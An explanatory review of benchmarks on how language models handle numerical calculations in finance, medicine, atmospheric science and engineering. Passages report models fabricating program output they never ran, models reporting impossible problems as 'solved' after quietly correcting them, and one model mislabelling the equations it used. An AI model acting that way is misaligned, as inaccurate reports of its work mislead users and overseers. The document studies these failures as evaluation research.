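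The question about LEDs describes seven of them wired in parallel, with a resistor in series, at "a voltage of 12 V and a current of 5 mA". Each LED needs 3.6 V, which leaves 8.4 V across the resistor. If 5 mA is the total current, the resistor gives off 8.4 × 5 = 42 milliwatts, the expected answer. If each LED draws 5 mA, the total is 35 mA and the resistor gives off 294 milliwatts, which was Claude's answer. Claude's arithmetic was correct for the second reading, though the wording favours the first.

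ChatGPT-5 declined to answer a question about the stress concentration factor of a metal composite, and Herambourg and colleagues counted this as a refusal. The factor describes how much a hole or notch raises the stress around it, but neither appears in the question. The standard formula for a round hole in a wide plate gives 1.3922, while the expected answer is 1.3924. Rounding the ratio of the two stiffness values, 78/132, to 0.591 partway through the calculation gives exactly 1.3924, so the answer key may contain a rounding error.

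Herambourg and colleagues give seven worked examples, one for each subject. In four of them, the expected answer depends on something the question leaves out. One of these four asks about the adult weight of a puppy, for which Omni's own calculator displays a range of 51.59 to 63.05 pounds. They chose the examples as illustrations, so the share among all 500 questions could be much lower. The chatbots tended to fail on the same questions, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.65, which could be because those questions were hard or because their expected answers were disputable.

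### Money

A model can fail many financial questions without making many calculation errors. In *Artificial Authority* (2026), Saturn, which sells AI software to financial advisers, tested 18 models on 121 questions about pensions, tax, debt and savings, and reported that they made mistakes 57% of the time. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, according to *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026). Omissions made up 55.5% of the failures, and invented or outdated rules another 8.4%. Calculation errors therefore made up at most 36% of the failures, or about one answer in five. Even on the easiest questions, which required no calculation, the models passed only 54% of the time.

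Credit card questions show the calculations more clearly. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (Hiray, Shah and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,800 questions based on 27 real card agreements. One agreement sets the minimum payment at 2% of the balance or $15, whichever is greater. If the whole balance is under $15, the customer pays all of it. Any overdue amount is added. On a $600 balance with nothing overdue, 2% is $12, so the minimum payment is $15. A model that answers $12 has calculated the percentage correctly but failed to apply the $15 minimum.

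With written reasoning, Gemini 3.0 Pro was the most accurate of the eleven models tested. It got 70.5% of its answers within 0.2% of the reference and 77.6% within 5%. About three quarters of the answers that missed the 0.2% tolerance also missed the 5% tolerance, so rounding is unlikely to have caused most of its failures.

Hiray and colleagues then read 50 wrong answers by gpt-oss-120b, one of the three best models. They found a misapplied formula or rule in 35, a missed condition in 27 and an arithmetic error in only 7. Some answers had more than one fault. Having the models write programs raised scores at 5% tolerance by only 0.9 to 6.2 points, which also suggests that arithmetic was a minor source of error.

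In the ORCA test, by contrast, calculation and rounding together caused two thirds of the errors. The exact-match rule explains part of the difference, because many tiny deviations count as errors under it. The questions also differ, since the compound-interest formula is standard textbook material, whereas the rules for a late fee have to be found in an agreement of about 9,000 words.

*FinChain*, a test of step-by-step financial problems, has an example in which flawless algebra leads to a wrong answer. *FinChain* (2025) quotes GPT-5-mini's solution to a problem about rebalancing a portfolio, which means selling some assets to buy others until each has its target share. The model wrote

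47,408 + x = 0.8 × (60,427 + x)

and correctly solved this for x = 4,668. But moving money within a portfolio does not change its total value, so the x on the right should not be there. Without it, x = 0.8 × 60,427 − 47,408 = 933.60, and the model's answer is five times too large. Among six models that answered the same 200 questions, the stronger ones failed mostly through arithmetic errors and misapplied formulas. Weaker models also made up steps or produced answers that the grading program could not read.

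The reasoning model o1 also makes both kinds of error. In a sample of 400 of its responses to financial calculations, *XFinBench* (2025) found that wrong answers came mainly from rounding in intermediate steps and from wrong or incomplete formulas. Rounding errors often occurred in solutions with otherwise correct reasoning.

Older models had much more trouble with calculations. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) used questions in the style of the exams for the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification, which is for investment professionals. GPT-4o answered 79.5% of the conceptual questions correctly but only 44.7% of those that required a calculation. Giving models passages from reference material raised their conceptual scores by two to three points but barely changed their calculation scores. Newer models had largely closed the gap between the two types of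 question.

Wrong answer keys distort finance scores too. In *FinanceReasoning*, Tang, E and colleagues (2025) rechecked four older sets of financial problems and corrected or clarified between 10% and 30% of the questions in each. On one of these sets, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 71.0% to 83.5%, even though the new grading was stricter. On the 238 hardest problems in their own, larger collection, o1 scored highest, reaching 89.1% by writing programs.

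Their corrected questions can still leave out which convention to use. In one, a hedge fund turns $120 million into $162 million. It charges 2% of the final value, and then 20% of the profit once returns pass a 5% hurdle. The expected answer, a net return of $32.21 million, is correct if the fund charges the 20% only on profit above the hurdle. Some funds charge it on the whole profit once they clear the hurdle, which would make the net return $31.01 million.

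### Medicine

Doctors use calculators for quantities such as kidney function, drug conversions and heart attack risk. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) turns 55 of these calculators into 1,047 questions. Each question comes with a patient note, averaging about 530 words, and requires one value as the answer.

A kidney example appears in Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*. An 87-year-old man weighs 48 kg and has 1.4 milligrams of creatinine, a waste product, in each decilitre of blood. The Cockcroft–Gault formula estimates how much blood his kidneys clear of creatinine:

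(140 − 87) × 48 / (72 × 1.4) = 25.24 millilitres per minute.

To get this right, a model has to recall the formula, find the three numbers in the note and do the arithmetic. It must also use the man's actual weight, because it is below the ideal weight for his height. Of the 55 calculators, 36 use an equation like this one, and most of their answers count as correct if they are within 5% of the true value. The other 19 add up points for symptoms and risk factors, and the total has to match exactly.

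Khandekar and colleagues found GPT-4 to be the best of eight models in 2024. It scored 20.8% when it answered immediately, 37.9% with written reasoning and 50.9% when the prompt also contained a solved example for the same calculator. They sorted its errors by cause:

| Share of all GPT-4 answers | Written reasoning | Written reasoning and a solved example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 51% |
| Wrong formula or rule | 35% | 20% |
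| Wrong input from the note | 19% | 13% |
| Wrong arithmetic | 8% | 16% |

The share of arithmetic errors doubled when the model saw an example, partly because Khandekar and colleagues counted only the first error in each answer. If the formula was wrong, they didn't count any arithmetic error that followed. A fairer comparison uses only the answers with the right formula and inputs. Of these, 17% had wrong arithmetic without the example (8 out of 46) and 24% with it (16 out of 67). The remaining increase may come from harder formulas that GPT-4 could attempt only after seeing the example. GPT-4 itself classified the errors, and its labels were right in 89% of the 200 cases that the researchers checked by hand.

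GPT-4 made one of the arithmetic errors while estimating a patient's LDL cholesterol. It chose the right formula and found the right values, but calculated 215 − 10 − (385 / 5) as 142 instead of 128.

Final-answer scores also did not reflect faulty steps. When *From Scores to Steps* (2025) graded each stage of a calculation separately, on a cleaned version of the test, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%, according to a survey of results in Krohn-Grimberghe's *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026).

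#### Corrections to the test

The original MedCalc-Bench scores are unreliable because many of the benchmark's expected answers were wrong. GPT-4 had extracted the patient values for most of them, and medical professionals then reviewed those values. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had a newer model recompute the answers several times without seeing the originals. They concluded that at least 27% of the original answers were probably wrong or impossible to compute from the note. Three physicians then worked through 50 of the cases with the largest disagreements. Their results matched the original answer in 20% of cases and the recomputed one in 74%. The original answers made leading models look 16 to 23 percentage points less accurate than they were.

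The programs that calculated the answers also had errors. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20, including a misspelt variable name ("liver_diease") that gave every patient with liver disease zero points for it in one of the scores.

Krohn-Grimberghe also added the formula or scoring rule to the prompt to test how much of the difficulty was remembering it. The accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. GPT-5.2, with its highest reasoning setting, web search and tools, solved 140 of the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V missed in its best run. If GPT-5.2 could also solve everything that GLM-4.6V solved, its total would be 94.7%. Of the 58 questions GPT-5.2 missed, 29 were faulty or ambiguous, and counting those as correct would raise the total to 97.4%.

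Krohn-Grimberghe uses these gaps to attribute about 30 points of the test's difficulty to recalling formulas, 5 to 13 to arithmetic and 3 to 5 to reading the note. The figure for formulas comes from a direct comparison. The split between arithmetic and reading is much less certain, because GPT-5.2 is a stronger model in every respect and also had tools. GLM-4.6V could also run Python code, with or without the formula, so its scores are weak evidence about arithmetic in prose.

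#### The newest results

Zhong and colleagues used a corrected, 1,100-question version of the test. GPT-5.5 wrote a program for each of the 55 calculators, and a small model, Qwen3-8B, only had to find the inputs in the patient notes. This combination scored 86.7%. After training on the task, the small model scored 69.5% when it wrote the final answer itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.2% in a separate evaluation in which it could run Python code.

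With a computer doing the arithmetic, 146 answers were still wrong. The small model had misread the note in 80 of them. One patient with chest pain was taking atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The model didn't infer that he had high cholesterol, so his heart-risk score came out as 4 instead of 5.

The other 66 errors arose after the model had found all the inputs correctly. One program had to convert 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone into an equivalent dose of dexamethasone, another steroid. It checked whether the drug's name contained "cortisone" before it checked for "hydrocortisone", so it used the conversion for cortisone. It returned 4.89 mg instead of the expected 6.029 mg.

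The expected answer, 6.029 mg, is slightly low. The standard equivalence is 20 mg of hydrocortisone to 0.75 mg of dexamethasone, a factor of 0.0375, which gives 6.110 mg. Rounding the factor to 0.037 gives 6.029 mg. A model that converted the dose exactly would differ from the answer key by 1.3% and would pass only because of the 5% tolerance.

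## Calculations in science and engineering

*SciBench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on 869 problems from college textbooks in physics, chemistry and mathematics. The best system's average score was 43.22%. In one example, GPT-4 wrote the correct formula for the ratio of blue to red light from an object at room temperature but calculated it as 4.39 × 10⁻¹⁶ instead of 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶.

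By 2026 the best models solved nearly all the problems in some comparable sets, so newer tests also include problems where the usual method fails and problems that have no solution.

### Atmospheric science with a computer doing the arithmetic

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.0% on AtmosCoder-Bench, a set of 436 checked problems that Ran and colleagues took from 13 textbooks on subjects such as cloud physics, air pollution and the movement of weather systems. As in their comparison with multiple choice, a model writes a Python function whose output must be within 5% of the reference. A problem can require as many as 14 numbers, and it counts as solved only if all of them are right.

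Scores ranged from 41.1% for Qwen-2.5-72B, an older model, to 97.6% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on. GPT-5.5 solved 99.5% of the problems in at least one of three runs, but 94.7% in all three.

The top scores may be slightly too high. When a textbook gave no answer, Ran and colleagues kept the problem only if models from three developers agreed on an answer. Two of those models were GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so this process excluded any problem that either one always got wrong.

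Small models depended heavily on formulas in the question. In 169 of the problems, the original textbook wording supplied formulas or constants that a specialist would know. When Ran and colleagues removed this information, the score of the small model Qwen-3.5-9B fell from 87.6% to 69.0%, while that of GPT-5.5 without reasoning fell only from 97.8% to 96.1%. Similarly, on the medical calculators, adding the formula to the prompt raised GLM-4.6V's score by about 30 points.

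Tests built the same way gave similar results in other fields. On 131 problems from hydrology, environmental chemistry, ecology and soil mechanics, five models ranked in the same order as on the atmospheric problems and scored from 42.0% to 93.1%.

### Four recurring failures

A computer did the arithmetic on AtmosCoder-Bench, so most failures must have another cause. Ran and colleagues read the hardest problems and found four recurring kinds of failure.

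#### Long products with mixed units

In one problem, a cloud holds 0.2 grams of liquid water per cubic metre, in droplets with an average radius of 4 micrometres and a standard deviation of 0.6. The air rises at 8 metres per second. The task is to find the supersaturation, the percentage by which the water vapour exceeds the saturation level.

The first step is to count the droplets. The average of their cubed radii is

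4³ + 3 × 4 × 0.6² = 68.32 cubic micrometres.

An average droplet therefore weighs about 2.86 × 10⁻¹⁰ grams, and a cubic metre of cloud contains about 700 million of them. A micrometre is 10⁻⁶ metres, so a cubic micrometre is 10⁻¹⁸ cubic metres. If a model doesn't cube the conversion factor, its result is wrong by a factor of a trillion. The model still has to calculate the density of the air from a pressure in kilopascals, work out the effects of heat and vapour diffusion, and calculate the final percentage.

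The correct answer is 0.52%, and 12 of 48 runs reached it. The non-zero wrong answers ranged from about 10⁻²⁰ to 10²⁰, and no two were the same. One model gave 5.6 × 10²⁰ in one run and 7,143 in another. The scatter suggests that the runs failed at different steps, which Ran and colleagues confirmed by reading the solutions. A user would notice most of these errors, unlike the errors of a few dollars in the bank balances.

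#### Lost conservation of mass

A short derivation can also fail if it does not account for all the material. In another problem, air 500 km from the centre of a cyclone flows inward at 3 metres per second, in a layer 1 km deep. The air has to leave through the top of the layer, and the task is to find how fast it rises.

The air enters through the side of a cylinder with radius R and height h, which has an area of 2πRh. It leaves through the top, which has an area of πR². If no air disappears, the inflow speed u and the updraft w satisfy

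u × 2πRh = w × πR², so w = 2uh/R = 0.012 metres per second.

Eleven of the 16 configurations (each a model with reasoning either on or off) answered 0.006 in at least some runs. In those runs, they used the right inputs and principle but left out the factor of two. Ran and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in chemistry problems, where models wrote each reaction correctly but the amounts of an element did not balance across the whole set of reactions.

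#### A formula outside its range

Rossby waves are very long waves in the ocean and atmosphere that result from the Earth's rotation. In an ocean of depth H, their speed is

c = −β / (k² + f²/(gH)),

where k is 2π divided by the wavelength, β and f describe the Earth's rotation at the given latitude, and g is gravity. In a very deep ocean the second term in the bracket is negligible, which leaves the simpler formula −β/k².

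The problem concerns a wave 10,000 km long in an ocean 4 km deep. Here k² is 3.95 × 10⁻¹³ and f²/(gH) is 2.71 × 10⁻¹³, so the second term is about two thirds as large as the first. DeepSeek-V4-flash, answering in prose, still used the simple formula in all three runs. It also dropped the minus sign and answered 41.0 metres per second instead of −24.31, which makes the wave too fast and reverses its direction.

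Other formulas come from measurements, so a model has to remember them exactly. One problem is to calculate how many droplets of sea spray rise from the ocean in a wind of 10 metres per second. The formula, published in 1986, raises the wind speed to the power 3.41. If a model used 3.31 instead, its answer would be 21% too low. Only 5 of the 16 configurations solved this problem, but Ran and colleagues caution that the other 11 may have failed for different reasons.

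#### Confusion of related quantities

Models also mixed up radius and diameter, or gave the amplitude of a variation when the question asked for the full range. One problem describes a group of particles with a mean diameter by weight of 5 micrometres and asks what fraction is smaller than 1 micrometre, first by weight and then by number. The expected answers, 2.3% and 65.0%, differ so much because a particle's mass grows with the cube of its diameter, so a large number of small particles can weigh very little. A model that uses the weight distribution for both parts gets the second answer badly wrong.

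Ten configurations failed this problem, possibly in part because of its wording. The question gives 5 micrometres as the mean diameter, but the reference solution treats it as the median, with half the mass below it. The mean and median differ in a distribution of this shape. Treating 5 micrometres as an ordinary mean gives answers of about 5% and 78%, and the grader would mark both wrong.

### Problems that defeat the usual method

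Models could score high on textbook problems by repeating familiar solutions. To test this, Ran and colleagues made what they call traps by changing one condition in each of 67 of the problems so that the usual method no longer gave the right answer. They calculated the usual method's answer in advance and kept a trap only if that answer differed from the correct one by more than the 5% tolerance.

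One trap changes only one word of the original problem. The task is to find how fast the wind changes the temperature at a fixed place, given that the temperature rises by 5 °C for every 100 km to the east. The original has an "east wind", which in meteorology means a wind from the east, so it brings warmer air. The trap has an "eastward wind" of 20 metres per second, which blows towards the east and brings colder air, so the temperature falls by 0.001 °C per second. In 8 of 27 runs, the model answered that the temperature rises at that rate.

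The hardest of the traps that Ran and colleagues describe in detail involves two balls on a frictionless surface. Someone pushes them straight at each other, and the Earth's rotation makes each one curve slightly to its right. The task is to find the speed at which they just miss. If S is the distance between their centres, d is their diameter and f again describes the Earth's rotation, the usual method gives

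v = f × S² / (4d),

while the exact answer is

v = f × (S² − d²) / (4d).

When the balls start 100 diameters apart, the usual method is off by only 0.01%. In the trap version of the problem, the balls are 4 cm wide and start with their centres 8 cm apart, so the usual method gives a speed that is 33% too high. Eighteen of 27 runs, from seven of the nine configurations tested, gave exactly this wrong speed. Only five runs were correct, although the same models had solved the original problem.

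Across all the traps, the strongest models did much better than this example suggests. When they had solved the original problem, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning failed the trap only 3% of the time, compared with 36% for Qwen-3.5-9B without reasoning. Ran and colleagues conclude that frontier models are still weak when a special condition rules out a familiar method. Their data support this for problems at the edge of an approximation's range, like the one with the balls, because only 42% of all runs on such problems succeeded. But the two best configurations got about 96% of all the traps right.

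That 96% may overstate how well the models do, because GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of the 67 traps, and Ran and colleagues kept a trap only if a strong model could find the correct answer.

### When the stated method differs from the one used

A wrong answer can come with a correct description of the method. One trap gives the heat flow averaged over a layer of air, but the formula for the strength of rising air currents needs the heat flow at the ground, which here is twice the average. GPT-5.5 correctly labelled the number as a layer average in its program, then used it in the formula as the ground value. It got 2.80 metres per second instead of 3.53.

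#### The smoke-plume problem

A fictional factory emits 10 grams per hour of a strong-smelling gas from a stack 10 metres high. The wind blows at 2 metres per second on a completely overcast night, and people can smell the gas at concentrations down to 5 × 10⁻⁷ grams per cubic metre. The task is to find the greatest distance downwind at which they can still smell it. For a plume that spreads out evenly around its centre, the concentration at ground level directly downwind is

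C = Q / (π u σy σz) × exp(−H² / (2σz²)).

Q is the emission in grams per second, u the wind speed and H the height of the stack. The widths σy and σz describe how far the plume has spread sideways and vertically, and both grow with distance. Engineers read them from charts or calculate them from equations fitted to measurements. The problem explicitly requires the Pasquill–Gifford coefficients in the version by Turner. Another widely used set of equations is by Briggs, and it gives a different distance:

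| | Turner, as in the reference solution | Briggs |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest distance | 0.545 km | 0.470 km |
| Sideways spread (σy) there | 39.5 m | 36.8 m |
| Vertical spread (σz) there | 19.7 m | 21.6 m |
| Concentration there | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ g/m³ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ g/m³ |

When the models answered in prose, 23 responses used the Briggs equations, and 21 of these called them Turner's. GPT-5.5 with reasoning was among the models that mislabelled them, but the rest of its calculation was correct. Because these solutions name the required method, a reader would have to recognise the equations to catch the mismatch.

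Weaker models failed earlier in the problem. Qwen-3.5-397B replaced 0.08x/√(1 + 0.0001x) in one of the Briggs equations with 0.08x^0.90, which at 500 metres makes the plume 21 metres wide instead of 39. DeepSeek-V4-pro assumed that the air must be stable because it was night. The air is stable on many clear nights, when the ground cools quickly, but full cloud cover holds the heat in.

Only 2 of 48 runs with code solved the problem, and no configuration solved it in most of its runs. Ran and colleagues nevertheless left it out of their statistics on the limits of the best models. They regard the models' equations as other fits to Turner's charts, for which the reference solution uses one published fit. The 14% gap in distance is therefore partly a difference of convention. The wrong label is also a less serious error than it would be if the two sets of equations were unrelated.

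#### Invented program runs

A model can also claim to have run a program when it has not. Ran and colleagues searched the stored responses for such claims, and two experts confirmed ten cases. Eight came from ClimateGPT, a pair of language models adapted to climate topics, two came from Qwen-3.6-27B, and none came from frontier models.

In one case, ClimateGPT-70B wrote out a session in which a nonexistent grading program returned 1,500,000. The model's function actually returned 0.000005, which was correct. The answer passed because the real grader ran the function instead of reading the text, where the number was 300 billion times too large.

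Qwen-3.6-27B's made-up output was much harder to spot. It presented nine results as the code's output, but they differed from the program's real output at the seventh digit. There may be more cases than these ten, because the search covered only certain phrases and excluded the models' reasoning text.

### Engineering problems that combine two regimes

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, tested 14 models on mechanics problems without tools, so the models had to do the arithmetic themselves. Two independent numerical methods produced every answer in the key, and their results had to agree to one part in a million. A model's answer usually had to be within 1% of the key.

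Each standard problem covers a single topic, such as a heated column that may buckle or a framework with one hot member. Thirteen models attempted the 52 problems, and 11 solved at least 45. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra solved all 52. The other two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, solved only 13 and 11, respectively.

Yang and Wang then wrote 25 harder problems, each combining two kinds of behaviour that textbooks usually treat separately. For example, a steel beam springs back after a small load but stays bent after a large one, and a rotating disk can be partly in each state. Scores on these problems ranged from 0 for Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b to 25 for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6-Astra.

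Seven models solved at least 22 of the 25 problems, but that is too few problems to rank them. Repeated runs showed a clearer difference. GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 in each of three runs. GPT-6-Sol solved 23 in its first run, but only 16 of the problems were solved in all three of its runs.

#### A shortcut that gets one number right

One type of problem concerns a thin, slightly arched strip, clamped at both ends, that snaps through to the other side when pressed hard enough in the middle. A common textbook shortcut approximates the strip's bent shape with one smooth curve instead of a sum of many. In Yang and Wang's example, the shortcut gets the force needed to make the strip snap through right to within 0.3%, but its bending moment at the clamps is off by 68%.

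The bending moment depends on how sharply the strip curves at the clamp. The shortcut leaves out small ripples, which barely change the strip's overall shape but can change its curvature a lot. A model that used the shortcut would have passed at 1% if the question had asked only for the force, but Yang and Wang asked for four numbers and the type of instability, and required all of them to be right.

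Claude Sonnet 5 solved 13 of the 25 problems, and 7 of its 12 failures matched a known textbook shortcut. In four of these, it used the single curve for the snapping strip. But its score can't be fairly compared with the others, because Yang and Wang chose the problem types partly by looking for ones that Sonnet 5 failed.

### How common unit errors are

Unit errors could explain some of the scattered answers to the cloud problem, but few tests count them separately. *CMPhysBench* (2025), a test in condensed matter physics (the study of solids and liquids), sorts the errors of 17 models by type. Unit or dimensional errors made up 49 of the 6,476 labelled errors, or less than 1%, and no model made more than six. Misused concepts and physical models accounted for 58%, and mathematical or logical errors for 26%. Answers in this field are often formulas instead of numbers, so there may have been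 few units to convert.

In engineering, where units matter in almost every line, Yang and Wang screened 3,679 replies for suspicious answers, including values on the wrong unit scale, such as newtons in place of kilonewtons. They found four with the wrong sign and none on the wrong scale. The screen would probably miss a unit error in the middle of a solution, because later steps can turn it into a wrong number that looks ordinary.

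Other tests don't measure unit errors separately. *PhysElite* (2026), a set of olympiad physics problems, groups unit conversion errors with arithmetic slips and wrongly substituted values. The AtmosCoder-Bench grader converts units before it compares answers, so a correct result in a different unit passes. Models seldom give a final answer in the wrong unit, but nobody has good figures on how often they get a conversion wrong in an intermediate step.

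In *EngiBench* (2025), average accuracy on basic engineering problems rose from 82.9% to 85.5% when the prompt included formulas, constants or unit conversions. Missing conversions could therefore account for roughly 2.6 percentage points at most, because the formulas and constants helped too. Accuracy was 89.4% when the problems were stated as pure mathematics with no engineering context, so about one answer in ten was still wrong.

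#### Arithmetic or method

Studies disagree about whether models get technical problems wrong mainly because of arithmetic or because of the method, and the answer depends largely on the test. Three experts read 137 wrong answers from the engineering test by Gull and colleagues. Calculation slips were the largest category of error for all four models they examined, including Claude Sonnet 5. The experts classed an error as a slip only if no more serious category applied, so they probably did not overcount slips. The test's tolerance is about 0.2%, which exposes small arithmetic errors that would pass at 5%.

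In *TPS-CalcBench* (2026), a test on heat shields for hypersonic vehicles, the most frequent error was choosing the wrong formula, which made up about 18% of all labelled errors. This figure is uncertain because the model that graded the solutions often reached its length limit before listing the errors. In *Using Large Language Models for Solving Thermodynamic Problems* (2025), the stronger models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, mostly made wrong assumptions on the simple problems, while the weaker ones, Llama 3.1 and Mistral's chatbot, mostly made numerical errors or used wrong equations.

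### Problems with no solution

Yang and Wang also wrote 30 pairs of problems. Each pair has a valid version and an impossible one that differs in a single value or assumption. In some impossible versions, a beam carries more than the load that would collapse it, and in others a disk spins faster than the speed that would burst it. The instructions did not mention that a problem might be flawed. Every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". A model counted as rejecting a problem if it chose "cannot solve" or withheld a required answer.

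One pair describes a beam 7.8 metres long that rests on soil, which can push the beam up but cannot pull it down. Two heavy loads press on the beam, the larger near the right end, so the left end lifts by 3.49 mm. In the valid version, a gauge at the left end shows this lift. In the impossible version, the gauge shows that the end has moved down by 2.84 mm.

GPT-6-Astra pointed out this contradiction and answered "cannot solve". Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but then ignored the gauge, calculated the answer for a beam that lifts and reported "solved". Sonnet 5 took the gauge reading as proof that the end had stayed down, and Haiku 4.5 based its whole answer on the reading.

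| Model | Harder problems solved (of 25) | Valid versions solved (of 30) | Impossible versions rejected (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 29 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 28 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23 | 30 | 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23 | 30 | 27 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 23 | 26 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 22 | 30 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 25 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 19 | 20 |
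| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 18 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 20 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 16 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Models that solve more problems also tend to reject more impossible ones, but there are large exceptions. Opus 4.8 solved slightly more of the harder problems than GPT-5.5 but rejected only a quarter as many impossible versions. The model gpt-oss-120b rejected ten impossible versions, but its stated reason each time was the difficulty of calculating by hand, and it also rejected 14 of the valid versions, so its rejections do not reflect insight into the problems.

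#### Noticing the flaw and reporting "solved"

Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. They stated the flaw in all 12 replies, but in 11 they then solved a corrected problem and reported the original as "solved". Eight of those 11 replies were to beam problems, and in each the model ignored the gauge. In the twelfth reply, Opus 5 calculated the stress left in a beam after a load that the beam could not have carried.

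An engineer who reads the whole reply would learn about the correction, but software that reads only the status would not. Six of the 11 replies mentioned the correction in the answer format's field for a short reason, and the other five mentioned it only in the surrounding text.

Two language models, GPT-6-Sol and Sonnet 5.5, labelled each reply by whether it stated the flaw, so Sonnet 5.5 helped to label its own replies. Neither was given the name of the model that wrote a reply, but no human expert checked the labels. Yang and Wang also compared the numbers in the replies with the solutions to the corrected problems, and this supports the count of 11. The 12 in 90 covers only these three models, so it is not a failure rate for recent models in general. The seven models that solved at least 22 of the harder problems missed 13 of 210 impossible versions, or about 6%.

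Older and smaller models usually failed in other ways. On 14 of the 30 impossible problems, Sonnet 5 ran a check that should have revealed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion. Haiku 4.5 ran no such check on 21 of the 30. Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in eight of the problems it failed to reject, but in five of those it still gave numbers for the impossible situation.

The seven strongest models did worse on flaws in the standard problems, missing 43 of 140 (31%). In 25 of those replies, they neither checked for the flaw nor mentioned it. The models may have done worse because they examine the statement of a familiar problem less closely, but the flaws in the two sets differed in type, so the comparison does not prove this.

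#### A different answer format

Yang and Wang later retested four of the Claude models with the original answer format and with a second one, in which they replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. In neither version did they tell the model to check the problem first.

| Model | Impossible versions rejected: original → new format | Valid versions solved: original → new format | Both versions handled correctly: original → new format |
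|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

Every model that had room to improve rejected far more problems under the new format. One explanation is that "cannot solve" describes the solver, so a model that has found a sensible answer to a corrected version of the problem may not use that phrase, though it could still call the problem "flawed". But the new format also listed possible defects and required a reason, which could have prompted the models to check, so the effect cannot be attributed to the change from "cannot solve" to "flawed" alone.

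Three of the four models solved fewer valid problems with the new format, and Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each wrongly rejected two valid problems. Sonnet 5.5 had already rejected most of the impossible versions, and the new format did not improve its overall results. A technical problem also partly explains Sonnet 5's zero, since 6 of its 16 replies to the impossible versions never arrived.

The retest showed that such results can be unstable. In its first three runs with the original format, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems. About a day later, with the same prompts, it rejected 12, while its accuracy on the valid problems hardly changed. Yang and Wang could not determine whether Anthropic had changed the model or whether the model's answers vary this much without any change.

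### Textbook problems and professional work

A textbook problem usually contains all the necessary numbers and has one correct answer. Ran and colleagues removed problems that depended on a figure, on outside data or on a choice between several defensible methods. Yang and Wang used text-only problems. An engineer at work has to read drawings, find the relevant measurements, decide which of them to trust and choose what to calculate. A score of 97.6% on textbook problems does not measure any of these skills.

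Ran and colleagues had a good reason to exclude the smoke-plume problem from their statistics, because published equations for the same charts give different distances. But this kind of selection leaves out a choice that consultants face. A consultant who has to report how far a smell will carry must choose which equations to use and name them correctly so that others can check the result.

Closed-book tests can also make models look worse than they would be in practice. Engineers use simulation software and look up formulas, and a model with the same tools would not have to remember a coefficient from 1986 or work out a beam's deflection in prose. An engineer with a contradictory gauge reading could have the gauge inspected, but the models in Yang and Wang's test could only accept the reading, reject the problem or guess which part of it was wrong.

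## Whether wording and stated confidence reveal a wrong answer

Some models pointed out the flaws in the impossible engineering problems, but models usually give a wrong number without saying that anything is wrong. A reader can still ask the model how sure it is, look for cautious wording or ask the question again. A program can also read the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens.

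### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. For example, a test could measure it by having a model answer 200 calculations and state its confidence in each one.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 150 | 120 | 80% | 15 points |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 points |

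The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

(150 × 15 + 50 × 0) / 200 = 11.25 points.

Good calibration alone does not show which answers are wrong. The model got 150 of the 200 right, so if it had stated 75% every time, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence would not help anyone find the 50 errors. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence ranks the answers, using AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. For the confidence the model actually stated in the example, it is 0.60.

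### Asking for a percentage

Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026), in *DirEAG*, asked small open models for an answer and a numerical confidence in it. They compared this confidence with agreement, the share of five repeated answers that match the most common one. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, and GSM-Hard puts larger numbers into such problems.

| | Correct (single answer) | Calibration error: stated / agreement | AUROC: stated / agreement |
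|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 75.8% | 21.5 / 1.7 points | 0.71 / 0.85 |
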